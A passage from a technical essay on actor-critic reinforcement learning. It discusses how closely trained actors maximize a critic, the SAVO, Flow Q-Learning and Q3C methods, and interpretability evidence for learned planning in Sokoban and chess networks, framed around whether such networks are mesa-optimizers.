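In practice, the response is only as good as the actor's generalization from its training goals. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* that policies trained on a fixed dataset can do poorly on unseen goals that require them to combine skills. Training on imagined outcomes as additional goals helped significantly. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) needed a specially structured network to reliably reach goals beyond its demonstrations. Both papers study actors that learn by imitation, so they are only indirect evidence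 about actors trained on a critic.

A goal-conditioned actor also responds only to the goal it receives. Suppose a robot's motor weakens, and engineers update the critic so that it scores stronger commands more highly for the same goal. A refining agent would use the new scores at its next step. The frozen actor would act as before, because its inputs don't reflect the change. So Marino and colleagues are right that a single-pass actor can't handle changes to the critic that don't show up in its inputs, but "new objectives" is too broad a term for those changes.

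### Agents that keep learning

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent's weights stay fixed while it acts. If a DDPG agent keeps training after deployment, a change in its rewards will gradually change its critic, and the critic will then change the actor. The agent still doesn't compare actions when it makes a single decision, but over many decisions it runs a gradient search through the actor's possible weights, guided by an explicit score. This is enough for the structural definition. The optimizer is the actor, critic and update rule together, and the actor would stop improving if the critic were deleted.

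Such an agent can respond to new objectives without searching at decision time, but it responds more slowly than a refining agent. The one-weight actor needed several updates to move from 1.8 to −1 after its critic changed, and a real agent must first collect enough rewards to correct the critic. A refining agent with a new critic adjusts its next action. The speed of each system's response is therefore worth comparing, as well as whether it responds at all.

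*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) formally defines agents that never stop learning. It describes an agent as switching between members of a set of simpler agents, called a basis, in response to its experience. With a neural network, the basis might contain every possible setting of the weights, and gradient descent switches from one setting to the next. An agent stops its search if it eventually settles on one setting, which a continual learner never does.

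This separates frozen actors from learning ones only if everyone uses the same basis, and Abel and colleagues prove that every agent can be described as searching over infinitely many different bases. For example, if the basis consists of agents that each output one constant action, the frozen actor $a = 1.8s$ appears to switch between "always output 1.8" and "always output 3.6" whenever the state changes, and it may never settle. Abel and colleagues say only that we can understand agents *as if* they were searching. The formalism is therefore useful for saying when learning stops, but not for identifying which systems really contain a search. For that, we still have to check whether something is updating the weights.

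Steven Byrnes (2020) presents a more ambitious version of the whole-system view in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*. A steered optimizer has an inner algorithm that engineers write by hand. This algorithm learns a model of the world, makes plans and acts in one long run without resets. An outer layer monitors it and sends it signals such as rewards, which the inner algorithm uses to form its goals. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this, and that future AI systems are at least as likely to be steered optimizers as mesa-optimizers.

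A DDPG agent that keeps learning partly resembles a steered optimizer, because engineers wrote its update rule and rewards steer it while it runs. But it lacks the foresight that Byrnes requires of an optimizer, because it has no model of the world and makes no plans. His argument is still relevant because it shows that we can't infer a system's current goals from its learning algorithm alone. Those goals depend on what the system has learned so far, and they may not match the rewards. In an actor-critic agent, the critic can be wrong about what brings reward, and the actor will follow it until new experience corrects the error.

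That correction may never arrive. Byrnes gives the example of someone who refuses to try a drug for fear of becoming addicted. The person avoids the signal that would change their goals because they foresee its effect. An actor-critic agent can miss a corrective signal without foreseeing anything. If its critic wrongly gives an action a low score, the actor will avoid that action, and unless the agent happens to try it through random exploration, it never receives the reward that would correct the score.

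## How close actors come to the critic's maximum

The arguments for all three views mostly assume that a well-trained actor outputs the critic's best action. Textbooks sometimes do the same. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) derives DDPG's update from the premise that the actor "always outputs a maximizer". *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) more carefully describes the actor as attempting to approximate the critic's argmax.

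An actor can miss the critic's maximum because the critic's scores have several peaks and the actor climbs a low one. It can also miss because a single set of weights has to serve every state, or because the critic changes before the actor catches up. These causes need different tests. Marino and colleagues found that 100 more gradient steps raised a trained actor's objective only slightly on standard movement tasks. This suggests that shared weights and a changing critic do little harm on those tasks. It doesn't show whether the actor is on a low peak, since gradient steps that start at the top of one stay there.

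### Stuck on a lower peak

Suppose that in some state the critic is

$$Q(a) = \max\{\,3 - (a-1)^2,\; 5 - (a-4)^2\,\}.$$

This function has peaks of height 3 at $a = 1$ and height 5 at $a = 4$, with a valley between them at about $a = 2.2$. An actor that starts at $a = 0$ and follows the slope upward stops at $a = 1$, leaving an amortization gap of 2.

Large neural networks usually don't get stuck like this when they learn to classify images, because a loss that depends on millions of weights tends to have a path around its poor minima. Jain and colleagues argue that having many weights doesn't help an actor in this way. The peaks are in the space of actions, and the task's rewards determine their shape, so adding weights to the actor doesn't move them. The actor's update is also zero at $a = 1$, where the critic's slope is zero, however many weights the actor has.

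Extra weights can even make things worse. Suppose there is a second, equally likely state in which the critic is $5 - (a-4)^2$. An actor with one weight, which outputs the same action in both states, starts at 0 and climbs. At $a = 1$ the gradient from the first state is zero, but the gradient from the second is still positive and large enough to carry the action through the valley to 4, the best action in both states. If the actor has a separate weight for each state, the second state's gradient doesn't affect the first state's weight, so the action in the first state stays at 1.

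*An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) suggests that randomness could explain why reinforcement learning tends to avoid poor solutions. Exploration noise does give the critic data on other actions. But DDPG and TD3 update the actor using the critic's slope at the actor's own output, without the noise, so learning that there is a better peak elsewhere doesn't move the actor towards it.

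### Successive actors

Jain and colleagues' remedy, SAVO (Successive Actors for Value Optimization), keeps the critic and adds more actors. In each state, it works as follows:

1. The first actor learns as usual and outputs an action $a_0$.
2. The algorithm builds a surrogate for the critic by lifting every score below $Q(s,a_0)$ up to that level: $\Psi_1(s,a) = \max\{Q(s,a),\, Q(s,a_0)\}$.
3. A second actor, which receives the state and $a_0$, learns to climb the surrogate and outputs $a_1$.
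4. The next surrogate lifts all scores to the higher of $Q(s,a_0)$ and $Q(s,a_1)$, and a third actor learns to climb that.
5. The critic scores all the proposed actions, and the agent takes the best one.

In the example with two hills, the first actor is stuck at 1, so the surrogate is flat at 3 except between about 2.6 and 5.4, where the taller hill rises above that level. The surrogate no longer has the lower hill, and Jain and colleagues prove that the number of local peaks never increases from one surrogate to the next.

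A flat surrogate, however, gives a second actor that starts at 0 no slope to follow. SAVO therefore trains a neural network to approximate each surrogate, fitting it at the action the agent chose and at the action the current actor proposes. The network's output is smooth and tends to rise towards the high-scoring region. The approximation is a heuristic, but removing it hurt performance badly on the tasks with discrete actions.

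The final choice guarantees that the agent's action never scores below the first actor's. It doesn't guarantee the argmax, because every actor could miss the highest peak. (The main text states that policy iteration with this rule converges to the optimal policy when there is a finite table of states. The proof in the appendix establishes only that it converges, possibly to a local maximum.)

### What SAVO gained, and where

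To create tasks whose critics have many peaks, the researchers restricted the actions of four simulated bodies: a hopper, a walker, and single and double pendulums balanced on carts. Only actions inside a few randomly placed spheres are valid, a restriction that imitates worn hardware. If the hopper's actor outputs an invalid action, the simulator applies no torque for 0.008 seconds. On the pendulums, it pushes the cart to the left instead, because doing nothing is often the best action there and an agent could have scored well by choosing invalid actions.

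Three more tasks have discrete actions. In one, an agent crosses a grid and must pick the right tool to clear each mine. In the other two, the agent recommends items, from a simulated catalogue of 10,000 in one and from real film data in the other. The actor outputs a point in a space of item descriptions and the system recommends the nearest item, so the score can jump wherever the nearest item changes.

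Across these seven tasks, with ten runs of each, SAVO consistently did better than a single TD3 actor. It also beat several other ways of finding a good action:

- sampling several actions near the actor's output
- training an ensemble of actors and letting the critic choose
- searching with the cross-entropy method
- Greedy Actor-Critic, which trains the actor on the best proposals of a second, more random policy

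The comparisons with sampling and the ensemble matter most because those methods, like SAVO, give the critic several candidates. On the restricted bodies, good actions lie far apart, and samples close to a poor peak don't reach them. SAVO kept its lead when the researchers enlarged the simulated catalogue to 100,000 and then 500,000 items.

More actors also take more time. Jain and colleagues report these figures for simulated movement:

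| Agent | Return | Inference time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, one actor | 1,108 | 0.062 s | 619 MB |
| SAVO, three actors | 2,927 | 0.088 s | 640 MB |
| SAVO, five actors | 3,517 | 0.122 s | 681 MB |

Going from one actor to three multiplies the return by 2.6 and the time by 1.4. Going from three to five increases the return by another 20% and the time by another 39%. In other tests, the first extra actors also brought large gains and later ones added little.

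To check that a single actor was missing good actions, the researchers trained a SAVO agent with three actors until it performed optimally, then removed the extra two. The return fell considerably even though the critic was unchanged. They conclude that one actor can get stuck even when its critic is optimal. The test is persuasive, but the return may have fallen partly because the remaining actor had trained on the states that the full agent visited, and its own mistakes could lead it to states it had rarely seen. Plots of the critic on the restricted pendulum are more direct evidence, since they show the first actor's action on a lower peak and a later actor's action on a higher one.

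Two further experiments tested other explanations. If the problem were only that the actor kept habits from early training, resetting its weights and retraining it from stored experience should help. The first experiment reset either all the weights or only the last layer on the mining task, at three different intervals, and no version beat ordinary TD3. The second used SAC, which samples actions at random during training and so might be expected to cross valleys in the critic's values. SAC did better than TD3 on some restricted tasks and worse on the hopper and the double pendulum.

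These results show how far an actor can fall short of the critic's maximum, but not how often this happens, because the researchers designed the restrictions to create peaks. Without the restrictions, nearly all the methods did equally well. The critic for the ordinary pendulum has a single peak, and one actor finds it. The critic for the ordinary hopper has a broad high region with a clear path up to it. For the walker (six action dimensions) and the ant (eight), a two-dimensional plot leaves out too much information to show the critic's shape.

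The dexterous-hand tasks are a more natural test because nobody added invalid actions to them. A simulated hand with many joints opens a latched door, hammers a nail or turns a pen. SAVO learned faster than TD3 on these tasks. Jain and colleagues think this is probably because nearly identical finger movements can grasp an object, drop it or miss it, but they didn't measure the critic's peaks on these tasks.

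SAVO's success also affects what we can call a maximizer. The single actor on a restricted task maximizes the critic only locally. The full agent comes closer to the true maximum, but by scoring several candidates before every action. This is a small search, so the full agent meets the structural definition of an optimizer.

### One set of weights for every state

A single-pass actor has to fit its answers for all states into one network. Amos finds that such models work best when the solution changes predictably from one problem to the next, the solution has at most hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the range of problems isn't too wide. Robot actions have easily few enough dimensions, but whether the other two conditions hold depends on the task.

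The whole learning process can get stuck if the policy has too few weights. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) gives an example with two locations, left and right. The penalty is 1 per step for staying on the left, 0 for staying on the right, and 2 for crossing. The policy has one parameter, the probability of choosing "right", which applies in both locations. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and a 60% chance of starting on the left, always choosing "right" has an expected penalty of 1.2, compared with 5.4 for always choosing "left".

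A policy that starts near "always left" nevertheless stays there. An agent on the right would gain 1.2 by staying for one step before resuming the policy, but an agent on the left would lose 1.8 by crossing, since the policy would bring it straight back. The left location has far more weight in the average, so the gradient favours "left" in both places. With a separate parameter for each location, the agent would first learn to stay on the right. Crossing from the left would then be worthwhile, and the agent would learn to cross. The lack of separate parameters therefore leaves a gap of 1.2 on the right and also keeps "left" as the action with the highest value on the left.

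Sharing weights helped the actor in the example with two hills but traps the policy here, so it has no consistent effect. In practice, actors on standard tasks seem to rarely have too few weights. Jain and colleagues tried actors with three and four layers and saw no major differences, and Mysore, El Mabsout and colleagues (2021) argued in *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* that actors can be smaller without losing performance.

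One problem of this kind remains however large the network is. Suppose the hills at 1 and 4 change height as the state changes, and at some point the hill at 4 becomes the higher one. The best action then jumps from 1 to 4. An ordinary network's output varies continuously with the state, so it has to pass through 2 and 3, and for some states its action will fall in the valley. A bigger network can make the transition steeper, which affects fewer states. *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity* (2025), which studies trading strategies that offset financial risk, describes this as a lack of expressiveness in any method that represents its policy with such a network. SAVO's agent can jump because the critic can switch from one actor's proposal to another's.

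### A critic that keeps changing

Even when the critic has a single peak and the actor has plenty of weights, the actor takes time to follow the critic. Suppose the critic is $-(a-p)^2$ and its peak $p$ moves up by 0.1 between actor updates, each of which closes a fifth of the remaining distance. The actor's distance from the peak after each update settles at 0.4, which leaves its action's critic value 0.16 below the maximum. If the critic then stops changing, ten more updates reduce the distance to about 0.04.

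This kind of shortfall is mostly temporary. TD3 updates the actor less often than the critic, accepting more of this shortfall so that the critic is more reliable when the actor uses it. But a changing critic can also leave an actor on the wrong peak. If the hill at $a = 1$ was the taller one early in training and new data lower it below the other, the actor stays there, and more actor updates will not close the gap.

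*Actor-Critic without Actor* (Ki, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the lag by removing the actor. Its agent, ACA, starts each decision with a random action and refines it over a fixed number of steps. At each step it moves the action along the critic's slope and adds fresh noise, using less as it goes on. Diffusion models turn random noise into images in the same way, but they use a denoising network instead of the critic's slope.

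An ordinary critic would give poor guidance on actions that are mostly noise, so ACA's critic also receives the noise level. It learns from Bellman targets for clean actions, and when given a noisy version of a stored action, it learns to predict the score of the clean original. Many clean actions could have produced the same noisy one, so the prediction approximates an average of their scores, which should smooth out narrow peaks during the early steps.

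ACA uses the latest critic for every action, so its action choices don't lag behind the critic. On standard movement tasks, it learned faster than or about as well as ordinary actor-critic methods and agents with diffusion-based actors, and it used far fewer parameters than the diffusion-based agents. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lag, because ACA also explores differently. Ideally, it samples actions from a distribution proportional to $e^{wQ(s,a)}$, as in SAC, so by design it sometimes picks lower-scoring actions instead of the argmax. It queries the critic repeatedly to choose each action, as the refining agents in the previous section do.

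### Actors that can represent several good actions

A flow policy can represent more complicated distributions over actions than a deterministic or Gaussian actor. It turns a random vector $z$ into an action in small steps, following directions that a network has learned from data. If the data contain two good ways to grasp a cup, some values of $z$ lead to one and some to the other.

Training such a policy on a critic means sending the critic's slope backwards through all the steps, which is slow and often unstable. Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, avoid this with two policies. A flow policy $\mu_\theta(s,z)$ only imitates the dataset. A separate actor $\mu_\omega(s,z)$ produces its action in one step and minimizes

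$$-Q(s, \mu_\omega(s,z)) + \alpha\,\|\mu_\omega(s,z) - \mu_\theta(s,z)\|^2,$$

so it seeks a high score while staying close to what the flow policy does with the same $z$. The agent acts with this actor alone. On 73 tasks, most of them with a fixed dataset, the method performed strongly, and it often did much better than Gaussian and diffusion policies when the data contained several distinct kinds of good action.

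Because of the second term, even a perfectly trained actor doesn't maximize the critic. For example, suppose the critic is $4a - a^2$, which peaks at $a = 2$, and the flow policy outputs 1 for a given $z$. The loss is then lowest at $a = (2+\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$, which is 1.5 for $\alpha = 1$ and about 1.1 for $\alpha = 10$. The actor reaches 2 only if $\alpha = 0$. This gap is deliberate, because a critic trained on a fixed dataset is least reliable far from the data.

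An actor that can represent several peaks also doesn't necessarily choose the highest. Suppose the flow policy outputs 1 half the time and 4 half the time, and the critic is the earlier one with peaks of height 3 and 5. The critic's slope and the pull towards the flow policy are both zero at these two actions, so the one-step actor can settle on the same mixture. Its average score is 4, one point below the maximum.

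Researchers disagree about how much variety a one-step actor keeps when it learns from a flow policy. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the actor stays expressive because the flow policy captures the variety in the data. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) argues that copying a flow policy makes the actor less expressive, and instead trains a one-step policy directly to predict the average direction of the whole path from noise to action. The simplest version of this method often produced actions outside the permitted range. Clipping these actions made the critic's targets inconsistent with the policy's own output, which destabilized training, so the paper reformulates the policy.

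Larger systems may add further training terms that move the actor away from the critic's maximum. *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (2026) applied Flow Q-Learning to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The one-step actor learned from a frozen flow policy that takes 20 steps per action, and a third term in the actor's loss kept its actions close to those in the dataset. Such an actor is more accurately described as improving on its data with a critic's help than as maximizing that critic.

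### A critic whose maximum is easy to find

Q3C, the actor-free method with control points, finds its critic's exact argmax, so its amortization gap is zero. Korkmaz and colleagues tested it on restricted tasks built the same way as SAVO's, and compared it with TD3 and with NAF, whose critic has only one local maximum over actions in each state. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

| Restricted task | TD3 | NAF | Q3C |
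|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 783 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah | 2,277 | 4,867 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 1,407 | 462 | 1,974 |

Q3C beat TD3 on all three tasks, although results on the hopper varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. More surprisingly, NAF beat TD3 on the pendulum and did best of all on the cheetah. One explanation is that the exact maximum of a crude critic like NAF's can be a better action than a poor local peak of a detailed one. However, NAF did much worse on the hopper.

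The usefulness of an exact maximum depends on the critic. Q3C finds its critic's maximum exactly, but it still got a much lower return than TD3 on the ordinary ant task. Q3C's critic also depends on where its control points are. They cluster at the edges of the action range unless a term in the loss spreads them out, and removing that term cut the return on the ordinary hopper task from 3,206 to 1,921.

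Q3C still amortizes part of the maximization. One network maps each state to a list of candidate actions in a single pass, much as an actor with many outputs would. Training fits these candidates to make the critic's predictions accurate, and Q3C chooses among them only by comparing their scores.

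## Whether a trained actor can contain a search of its own

Q3C compares a short list of candidate actions because its designers wrote that step into the program. A single-pass actor has no such step written in, but training might build one into its layers, which would make the actor a mesa-optimizer.

### Room for a search in a fixed-depth network

In a postscript to his essay on direct and amortized optimization, Millidge wrote that for some problems, the best way for a network to output good solutions may be to solve each problem internally. People who mistake such a network for a purely amortized optimizer could overestimate its safety.

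But he thought current architectures make this hard. A search repeats a step many times and branches into alternatives, whereas a forward pass has a fixed length, usually lacks recurrence (a loop that feeds a layer's output back in), and has no built-in support for branching. He was fairly uncertain about this and said his view might change as networks grow or their designs improve.

He also noted that a search could span several forward passes if each one left information for the next, as happens when a language model writes out its reasoning. An actor without memory could store this information only in the world, for example in the position of its arm.

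One commenter found Millidge too confident about what a direct optimizer requires. The belief that it needs loops comes mostly from graph search, where a program visits possibilities one by one, and the commenter doubted that anyone knows whether other designs would work. Feed-forward networks can compute a very wide range of functions. The commenter also thought that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that they must be doing something like search. Another reader replied that large-scale training could instead produce heuristics that only look goal-directed.

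Limited depth rules out a literal copy of some searches. One step of gradient ascent on a critic with two hidden layers requires a forward and a backward pass through those layers. The actor that Lillicrap and colleagues used for joint angles and similar inputs has only two hidden layers, too few for even one such step. It could still do something simpler. If action 1 always scores 3 and action 4 scores $s$, an actor that switches from 1 to 4 when $s$ passes 3 could be comparing two scores or applying a threshold, and in a network this small there may be no difference between the two.

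### Does gradient descent favour search?

Even if a network has room for a search, training may not put one there. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that a search uses compute that could have gone into a better policy. Much of the disagreement in the comments was about what "search" means. The essay's author called a program more search-like the more it lists possible actions and evaluates their consequences. A commenter objected that this describes brute force, and defined a search as any process that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. People who search in this sense for solutions to hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and evaluate few complete solutions.

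The compute argument is strong against an actor that searches by brute force. QT-Opt evaluates its critic 128 times per decision, and an actor given the same compute could be a far larger network than the critic. It is much weaker against a general search method that needs only a few evaluations. In the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, a learned search is worthwhile when situations vary enough. Training therefore seems unlikely to produce a search in a robot that repeats one gait, and more likely to do so in an agent that faces a new puzzle every time.

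### Agents that behave as if they plan

Sokoban is a game of this kind. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid but can't pull the boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Sokoban without giving them a model of the game or a programmed search.

Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board. In the version later researchers studied most, three layers update this memory three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

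Guez and colleagues looked for planning in the agent's behaviour by measuring how well it generalized to new levels, how much data it needed and whether it benefited from extra thinking time. The agent had many of the characteristics they expected of a planner, and it outperformed other model-free agents designed to encourage planning.

Researchers give such an agent thinking time by holding it still at the start of a level while its network keeps updating its memory. An agent that only reacts to the board should gain little from this. But complicated heuristics might produce behaviour that looks like planning, so later researchers examined the network itself.

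### Reading and editing the agent's plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a DRC agent that solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They examined its memory with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or that the agent would never do so. A second probe made the same kind of prediction for the agent's own steps onto the square. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, and its 160 parameters were too few for it to compute a route itself. Both did far better than probes that received the board directly.

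Probes that predicted the agent's exact action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than their baseline, so the agent seems to store its plan as a map of routes instead of a list of moves. When Bush and colleagues viewed this map after successive updates, they saw several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some routes changed direction after reaching an obstacle.

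A probe can also pick up information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the agent used what the probe found, Bush and colleagues edited its memory in 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long route, and in 200 where a box could. They added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with edits based on untrained, random probes for comparison.

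| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These are large effects, although edits to the box's path in the first layer are clearly less reliable.

Another 200 levels tested foresight. In each, a box is beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target blocks the way to another box. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. Some edits that wrote part of the correct plan into its memory let it solve such levels without thinking steps.

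### What extra thinking time adds

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on standard difficult levels instead of handmade ones. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they used it to edit the memory, the box moved in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Edits tended to fail when the push would have trapped the box. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, so the box routes seem to be the more important part of the plan.

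Six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. About 6.9% of the levels went from failed to solved, and about 2.2% went from solved to failed. In the newly solved levels, the agent had been pushing the first box onto a target about four steps too early. During the thinking steps, the plan in its memory became longer and more accurate.

The agent also gains time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle near the start of a level, even though every step lowers its reward. Holding it still for six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. The probed plan also improved faster while the agent was circling than at comparable moments in other levels. Training therefore seems to have taught the agent to delay when its plan isn't ready.

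Taufeeque and colleagues still doubted that the agent was searching. They define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no stored values for plans, and the number of thinking steps a level required did not correspond to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They had low confidence in this negative conclusion.

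### From a plan to a search

A second study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of how the network's weights build the plan. The three layers together store 96 numbers for each square. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, a high value means that a box or the agent will leave the square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

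The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the agent by marking the first squares of possible routes.
2. Others extend each route a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles put negative values on a route, and the extending weights pass these back along it, which erases the dead end and lets another route emerge.
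4. If two routes lead away from the same square, the one with the higher value suppresses the other.

When the researchers removed the weights responsible for the fourth step, two equally good routes both stayed active. They also found the extending and suppressing weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. This network generates alternatives, abandons dead ends and settles on one route, so "search" seems a fair description despite the earlier doubts. Whether it contains an explicit objective is less clear. The path values behave somewhat like a critic's scores, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But they don't reflect a route's length, even though the training reward penalizes every step. The agent tends to take the shorter route because that route connects to the target first, and the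 researchers used this to make it take a longer one. Its preference for short routes therefore comes from the search procedure, not from a score that the procedure maximizes. This difference between a learned objective and the training reward is harmless.

The learned search also has limits. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output layers so that it could handle larger boards, then tested it on long zigzag levels. It solved levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however long it had to think. In the later work, multiplying the extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level. Long routes may therefore have been fading before they were complete, which more time wouldn't fix.

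### Networks without recurrence

The DRC has the recurrence that Millidge considered important, so it isn't a counterexample to his postscript. Bush and colleagues also examined a Sokoban agent built from a feed-forward network, a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. Probes for box routes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth. The network may therefore work out the box routes first, using successive blocks where the DRC uses repeated updates. Editing the first block steered the agent very reliably. But in two of the four levels illustrated in the paper, the network had no workable plan by the tenth block. Bush and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

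Chess provides evidence from a much larger network. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a programmed tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps separate information for each square of the board and moves information between squares through components called attention heads.

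The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. They then looked for signs that it represents not only the right move but also the player's next move after the opponent's reply. They found three:

- **Replacing activity.** They replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity on a slightly altered board. In layer 10, doing this at the destination of the later move had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the immediate move's destination, even the most sensitive other square had less than a third of the effect, measured in log odds.
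- **Blocking a connection.** One attention head often carries information from the destination of the later move to that of the immediate move. Blocking this single connection, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- **Predicting the later move.** A simple probe identified its destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random weights.

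This is good evidence that a fixed-depth network can look ahead, at least in positions chosen to require it. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which is what they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers more than one line and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though both abilities depended heavily on the position.

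Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails there or something else overrides it. The paper concludes that learned priors, which are general preferences for some moves over others, override the look-ahead. Finding a search inside an actor would therefore not prove that the search controls its actions.

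In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to reproduce the output of a search, using 10 million games and 15 billion annotations from the chess engine Stockfish 16. The policy had no programmed search beyond the current move, but it reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. This result doesn't show how the network chooses its moves. Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles Leela's network in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead.

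Such networks still fall short of programmed searches. Ruoss and colleagues could not reproduce Stockfish perfectly. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* (2026) tested a transformer trained only on examples and found that it played worse than algorithms with explicit search, though the gap was smaller in games against people. Whatever look-ahead these networks learn doesn't seem to fully replace a search that can run longer on difficult positions.

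### What carries over to a critic-trained actor

None of these studies looked inside an actor trained by DDPG, TD3 or SAC. The networks that they examined learned in other ways:

| Network | What it learned from | Role of a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agents (DRC and ResNet) | Rewards from their own play | State-value baseline |
| Leela's policy network | Games that an earlier model played using tree search | No critic's slope trains the policy |
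| Chess transformers of Ruoss and colleagues | Stockfish's annotations | The strongest networks predict action values themselves |
| DDPG actor | An action-value critic's slope | The actor's only teacher |

The Sokoban agents are the closest comparison, because they learned without a teacher that had already done the searching. They trained with IMPALA, an actor-critic method that, like PPO, reinforces sampled actions that turn out well. Their actor and critic are two small output heads on one shared network, so learning to predict values may have helped create the plans the actor uses. A DDPG actor usually shares no layers with its critic.

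The DRC also suits its task because it applies the same weights at every square, and a push works the same way everywhere on the board. Bush and colleagues note that agents built from fully connected layers, as is common for simulated robots, are unlikely to store their concepts by location.

The chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues score moves, which makes them more like critics than actors. If such a critic looked ahead to score actions, an actor trained on it could learn which actions score well without learning to look ahead itself.

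The deterministic policy gradient does not prevent an actor from learning to search. The critic's gradient reaches the actor's weights through the same backpropagation that trained the other networks. Finding the best move in a hard puzzle also takes the same amount of computation whichever signal trains the network. A deep or recurrent actor could therefore plausibly learn to search if its task resembled Sokoban. These results give much less reason to expect search in an actor with two hidden layers that maps joint angles to torques.

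### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would train a DRC network as the actor in a DDPG agent, with a separate network as the critic. The task would need both foresight and continuous actions, such as a version of Sokoban in which the agent pushes boxes with a force of any strength and direction. After training, researchers would freeze the actor, delete the critic and run four tests:

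1. Give the actor extra thinking steps and measure whether it solves more levels.
2. Train probes to predict its future routes, and compare them with probes on the raw board and on an untrained actor.
3. Edit a route in its memory and check whether its actions follow the edit.
4. Offer two good routes and check whether both appear in the memory before one suppresses the other. Then raise the internal value of the losing route and see whether the choice reverses.

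An actor that only refined a single plan could pass every test except the last, which checks for alternative plans and a score used to choose between them. If the actor failed, training the same network with IMPALA on the same task would help show whether the critic's slope or the task caused the failure. Researchers could also probe the critic before deleting it. If they found routes in the critic but none in the actor, the actor would probably have learned only the results of the critic's planning.

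A clear pass on all four tests would show that an actor trained this way can contain a search, but a failure would apply only to networks and tasks like those in the experiment. Testing the small actors that control most simulated robots would require probes for candidate torques instead of routes on a board. A good place to start would be states where the critic's value estimate has two peaks of nearly equal height across actions. An actor that searches over actions should represent both peaks, along with something that determines which one it chooses.

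## How the actor's errors and the critic's errors combine

When a critic's scores have two peaks, the higher one may be due to an error in the critic. In that case, an actor that finds the higher peak chooses a bad action even though it has maximized the critic's score. An actor stuck on the lower peak may choose a good action. The true value an agent loses is therefore not simply the sum of the actor's error and the critic's.

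### An identity for one state

Write $Q_{\text{true}}(a)$ for an action's true value in some state and $Q(a)$ for the critic's score. Let $a^*$ be the truly best action, $\hat{a}$ the action with the highest score, and $a_\mu$ the actor's action. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{true}}(a^*) - Q_{\text{true}}(a_\mu) ={}& \big[Q_{\text{true}}(a^*) - Q(a^*)\big] + \big[Q(\hat{a}) - Q(a_\mu)\big] \\
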